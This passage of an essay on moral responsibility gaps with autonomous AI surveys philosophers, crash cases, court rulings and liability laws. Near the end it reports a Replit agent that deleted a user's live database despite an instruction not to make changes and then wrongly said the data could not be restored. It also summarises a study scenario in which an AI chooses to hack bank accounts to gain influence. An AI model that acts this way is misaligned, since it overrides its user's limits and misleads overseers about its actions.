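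Sparrow considered whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the aircraft itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices reflect their work, so he compared them to parents whose children have left home. The commander is responsible for the weapons of today, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of stray shells. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, Sparrow thought it would be unfair to hold her responsible for its choice. To hold the aircraft responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thought punishment requires suffering of a kind that would make us feel remorse if we had punished the wrong machine. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but it is hard to believe that anyone would owe it an apology if it turned out not to be at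 fault.

He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to take the blame. He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

### How much control and foresight responsibility needs

The first two premises are convincing only if responsibility requires control over the particular thing the machine did. The lift's manufacturer could not have foreseen the executive's half-hour wait, but it could easily have foreseen that a lift that experiments while in use would sometimes leave someone waiting a long time. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a given lift will work. But surgeons and drivers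 rarely have such guarantees either, and we blame them when they ignore a known risk.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, in which Sven Nyholm replies to worries like Matthias's and Sparrow's, makes the same point with a device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who knows the device is dangerous and uses it anyway is responsible for the harm, even though the device is designed so that she can't predict what it will do.

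Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong. The vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted or prevented that particular mistake, but she is plainly to blame. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can't arise when the harm results from carelessness or malice.

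In the remaining cases, everyone took proper care. But nobody is to blame when an ordinary machine injures someone despite proper care either, and few people find that puzzling. Königs therefore asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if the machine were autonomous. He accepts that such conduct may exist, but thinks nobody has described it yet.

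The best answer may be that nobody knows what proper care is. Simpson and Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comparison assumes we can set standards of care for AI as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. An engineer who ran every test her profession expected in 2024 might have met a standard that was far too low. She would have a fair excuse, so the victim would have nobody to blame. If responsibility gaps arise this way, regulators and professional bodies can make them smaller by deciding what tests to expect.

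### Machines as supervised partners

Nyholm mainly objects to the picture of machines acting alone. He grants that an automated car is a fairly sophisticated agent, since it pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or correct it. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it does, and someone else gave it its goals. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would step in if necessary, so we hold the adult responsible even though the child carries the gun and does most of the work.

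Nyholm applies this to two crashes from 2016. One of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. A few months later, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks both answers can make sense, because the supervisors differ. If a driver is supposed to watch the road and take over, the driver is responsible. If engineers monitor the cars and rewrite their software whenever they dislike how the cars behave, the engineers are mainly responsible.

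To find the responsible person in a new case, he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and people's jobs matter too.

These questions can easily point to different people. The owner of a car chooses where it goes and can see the road, but only its maker understands the software and can change it. Nyholm raises this case and leaves it open. His account also depends heavily on the meaning of "supervise". A company can call someone a supervisor without giving her any real chance of noticing a problem, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The comparison with the bank robbery shows that some person is usually responsible for what a machine does, but it helps much less when several people each did part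 of the supervising. Nyholm also accepts that a real gap in responsibility could open if people lost control of a machine and couldn't stop it.

### Whether the practice could stretch to include machines

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology has not opened a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process rather than a fixed set of conditions. This challenges the third premise. People already correct machines in ways that resemble how they correct one another. If a benefits office retrains its program after a wrongful stop, the program may not repeat the mistake, and preventing repeated mistakes is one of the purposes of blame.

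It does little for the woman who lost her flat. She wants to know why the office thought she had a job, and for someone to admit that it was wrong. A chatbot could write her an apology, but as things stand it has nothing to lose and nobody could hold it to its promises. How people hold one another responsible may well change, but for now the third premise seems to hold.

Scholars also disagree about whether a responsibility gap would be bad. Königs thinks it would be fairly harmless, because careless people would still deserve blame and it might be fair to make even blameless people pay for the damage. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about the word "gap". Königs uses it for any absence of responsibility that results from a machine's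 autonomy, and he says that if the word implied a problem, he would deny that there are gaps.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will wrong someone whatever she does, and letting a machine choose might spare her the burden of that choice. The family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator would still want to know why, so part of what relieves her would harm them.

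### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has concentrated on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct, like a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque program.
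- A *public accountability gap* opens when officials can't explain their decisions to the public.
- An *active responsibility gap* opens when the people who build or use a system don't see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it.

The third poses the greatest threat to the benefits claimant. Caseworkers who met claimants used to have considerable discretion. When an office automates, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who choose the data. Many of them work for private contractors, whom voters can't remove and who may refuse to disclose how their systems work. A claimant whose record passed through five organisations may not be able to find out which one made the mistake.

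Only the culpability gap depends on the argument about control and foresight. The other three can arise with predictable software that does not learn. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, yet people who received its false debts struggled to get an explanation. Königs's objections to Matthias may therefore succeed without helping the claimant. Closing one gap can also leave the others open. For example, a compensation fund might pay the claimant promptly without ever telling her what had happened.

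### "The machine decided"

An office that tells a claimant "the machine decided" may mean that someone else made the decision, as a clerk does when she says "my manager decided". The clerk's reply works because it refers the claimant to the manager, who can be expected to answer for the decision. If a machine can't answer for its conduct, the people who used it still have to answer for the decision, so this use of "the machine decided" doesn't excuse them.

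The office may instead mean that the program malfunctioned, much as a driver might say that her brakes failed. That can be a good excuse, but the driver has to be ready to say when she last had the brakes checked. An official likewise has to explain why the office trusted the program and how it looked for mistakes. The phrase sounds more convincing than it is because it suggests both another decision-maker, as the clerk's reply does, and an event beyond anyone's control, as the driver's excuse does.

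This follows from the view that autonomy belongs in the space of reasons, but that view doesn't determine which person has to answer. The caseworker, her manager, the minister and the vendor can all give reasons, so someone still has to work out which of them owes the claimant a reason, and for what.

Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. On Kiener's account, Carol and Dan both have to answer for the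 crash, neither can avoid this by pointing to the other, and each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people are involved.

Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If testers, regulators and the dashboard's designers are included, a victim may have a dozen people to question. That is better than having none, but each may only explain why their own part went well. The rule also doesn't settle who, if anyone, is to blame, since Carol and Dan may both have been careful.

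One remedy is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier paper by Kiener, asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do. A head of department might announce, before the program stops its first payment, that she will answer for every payment it stops. Claimants would then know whom to contact, and she would be obliged to reply, although her announcement can't make her guilty of a mistake she had no part in.

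### The nearest operator

When nobody decides in advance who is responsible, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

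One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Much of the blame fell on the operators rather than on the designers of the light.

A more recent accident fits her description. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found that the software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the computer was driving. They also found that the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against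 Uber, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, so the case doesn't show that operators in a crumple zone are innocent. But her employer had asked her to watch a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake, a job that people do badly. It's hard to see why her inattention should be a crime if the decision to rely on her attention is not. In terms of tracing, others expected her to take responsibility, but the people who understood the software's weaknesses worked elsewhere.

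### How people assign cause and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 on measures that included how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

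In the first experiment, 50 participants read about an AI system that decides by itself to hack accounts after a user asks it to make money. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI chose for itself. In the third, with 160 others, the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking.

| What happens in the story | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
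|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

The user's blame falls from 87 to 50 once the AI chooses the hacking. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, but the user's conduct also changes, because in the second story she no longer asks for a crime. Comparing the second and third rows is a cleaner test. In the second row the AI chooses only the means, while in the third it also chooses the goal, after working out that money would give it more influence. The ratings hardly differ between these rows, so people may care more about who chose the crime than about how autonomous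 the chooser was.

They also judge people more harshly than machines for the same choice. A person who decides to hack the accounts gets a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. Even for the innocent request for money, a person gets 50 and an AI gets 26.

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company skipped the tests. Participants treated the developer as a major cause in both versions. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but had little effect on their ratings of the AI.

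In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and her blame from 50 to 28, although she had done the same thing as before. This suggests that a lawyer might reduce the blame placed on a user by describing the software in more detail.

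These results don't necessarily contradict Elish, even though participants mostly blamed the AI more than the person who had asked it for money. Participants had read a complete account of who did what. After a real accident, people have to find that out, and the operator is much easier to see than a decision made in an office two years earlier. The user in the story also wasn't an employee with a duty to watch the machine. All five experiments used the same kind of crime, so applying the numbers to a car crash or a stopped benefit would be unwise.

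The ratings measure what people think, which matters because ordinary people serve on juries. They don't show that an AI deserves 74 points of blame, and assigning blame to an AI doesn't compensate the victim.

### How the law has answered

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let owners shift responsibility onto their machines. The clearest example is a dispute that began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

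In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

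California's civil code has a similar rule. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Much like the space-of-reasons view, the statute rules out one excuse without settling who must answer for the harm. It also leaves some room for Matthias's gap, since a developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

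Juries can divide responsibility between a person and a company. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

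The jury put most of the blame on the person nearest the machine, but not all of it. Its percentages also fit Kiener's account better than they may seem to, because they only divide the money, and both McGee and Tesla had to explain to the families what they had done.

The European Union has dealt most directly with machines that change after their makers sell them. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A maker must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the maker wasn't careless. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The maker remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove her case, a court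 can presume the defect or its link to the harm once she has shown that it is likely.

A company that sold a learning lift could therefore no longer escape liability for an injury by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. It might still escape if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it wouldn't compensate Matthias's executive for the missed business deal, the woman whose benefit stopped, or a company that lost its customer records. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it in 2025.

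### Who answers for a deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

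The agent caused the deletion. It could describe what it had done and even call it a catastrophic failure, but this did not give Lemkin anyone to hold accountable.

Replit bears the most responsibility. It built a system in which an agent could change a live database after its user had told it to stop, and only Replit could have made the system enforce his instruction. Whether it also deserves blame depends on what it should have foreseen. It couldn't have predicted this deletion, but by 2025 it was well known in the industry that language models sometimes ignore instructions. On Königs's test, a company that relies on an instruction alone to protect live data hasn't taken proper care, and the safeguards Masad announced afterwards were ones engineers had used for decades.

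Putting most of the blame on Lemkin would make him a moral crumple zone, because he had no practical way to enforce his order, even though a quick reading of Nyholm's questions suggests he was responsible as the agent's supervisor. He did decide to keep the records where an experimental tool could reach them, and he would have to answer for that to anyone who depended on them. The company that trained the underlying language model should explain how reliably the model follows instructions and what the company told Replit about that.

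The engineer with the faulty booking service has more control than Lemkin had, so she bears more responsibility. She decides whether the agent gets the password to the customer database. If she hands it over to save herself ten minutes and the agent deletes the records overnight, she is to blame. If her manager orders her to let the agent work unattended on the live system, much of the blame is his. If she withholds the password and the agent gets in through a flaw in the vendor's software, the vendor has to explain the flaw. In all three cases, her employer owes its customers an explanation, because they dealt with the company and have never heard of the agent.

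She and her employer can settle some of this before she goes home by writing down who chose the agent's permissions, who checks that the backups work, and who will speak to customers if something goes wrong. If everyone does these jobs properly and the agent still destroys a day's bookings in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, nobody deserves blame, as with Williams's lorry driver. But the customers can still expect a named person to tell them what happened, and the company can still pay for the ruined holidays.
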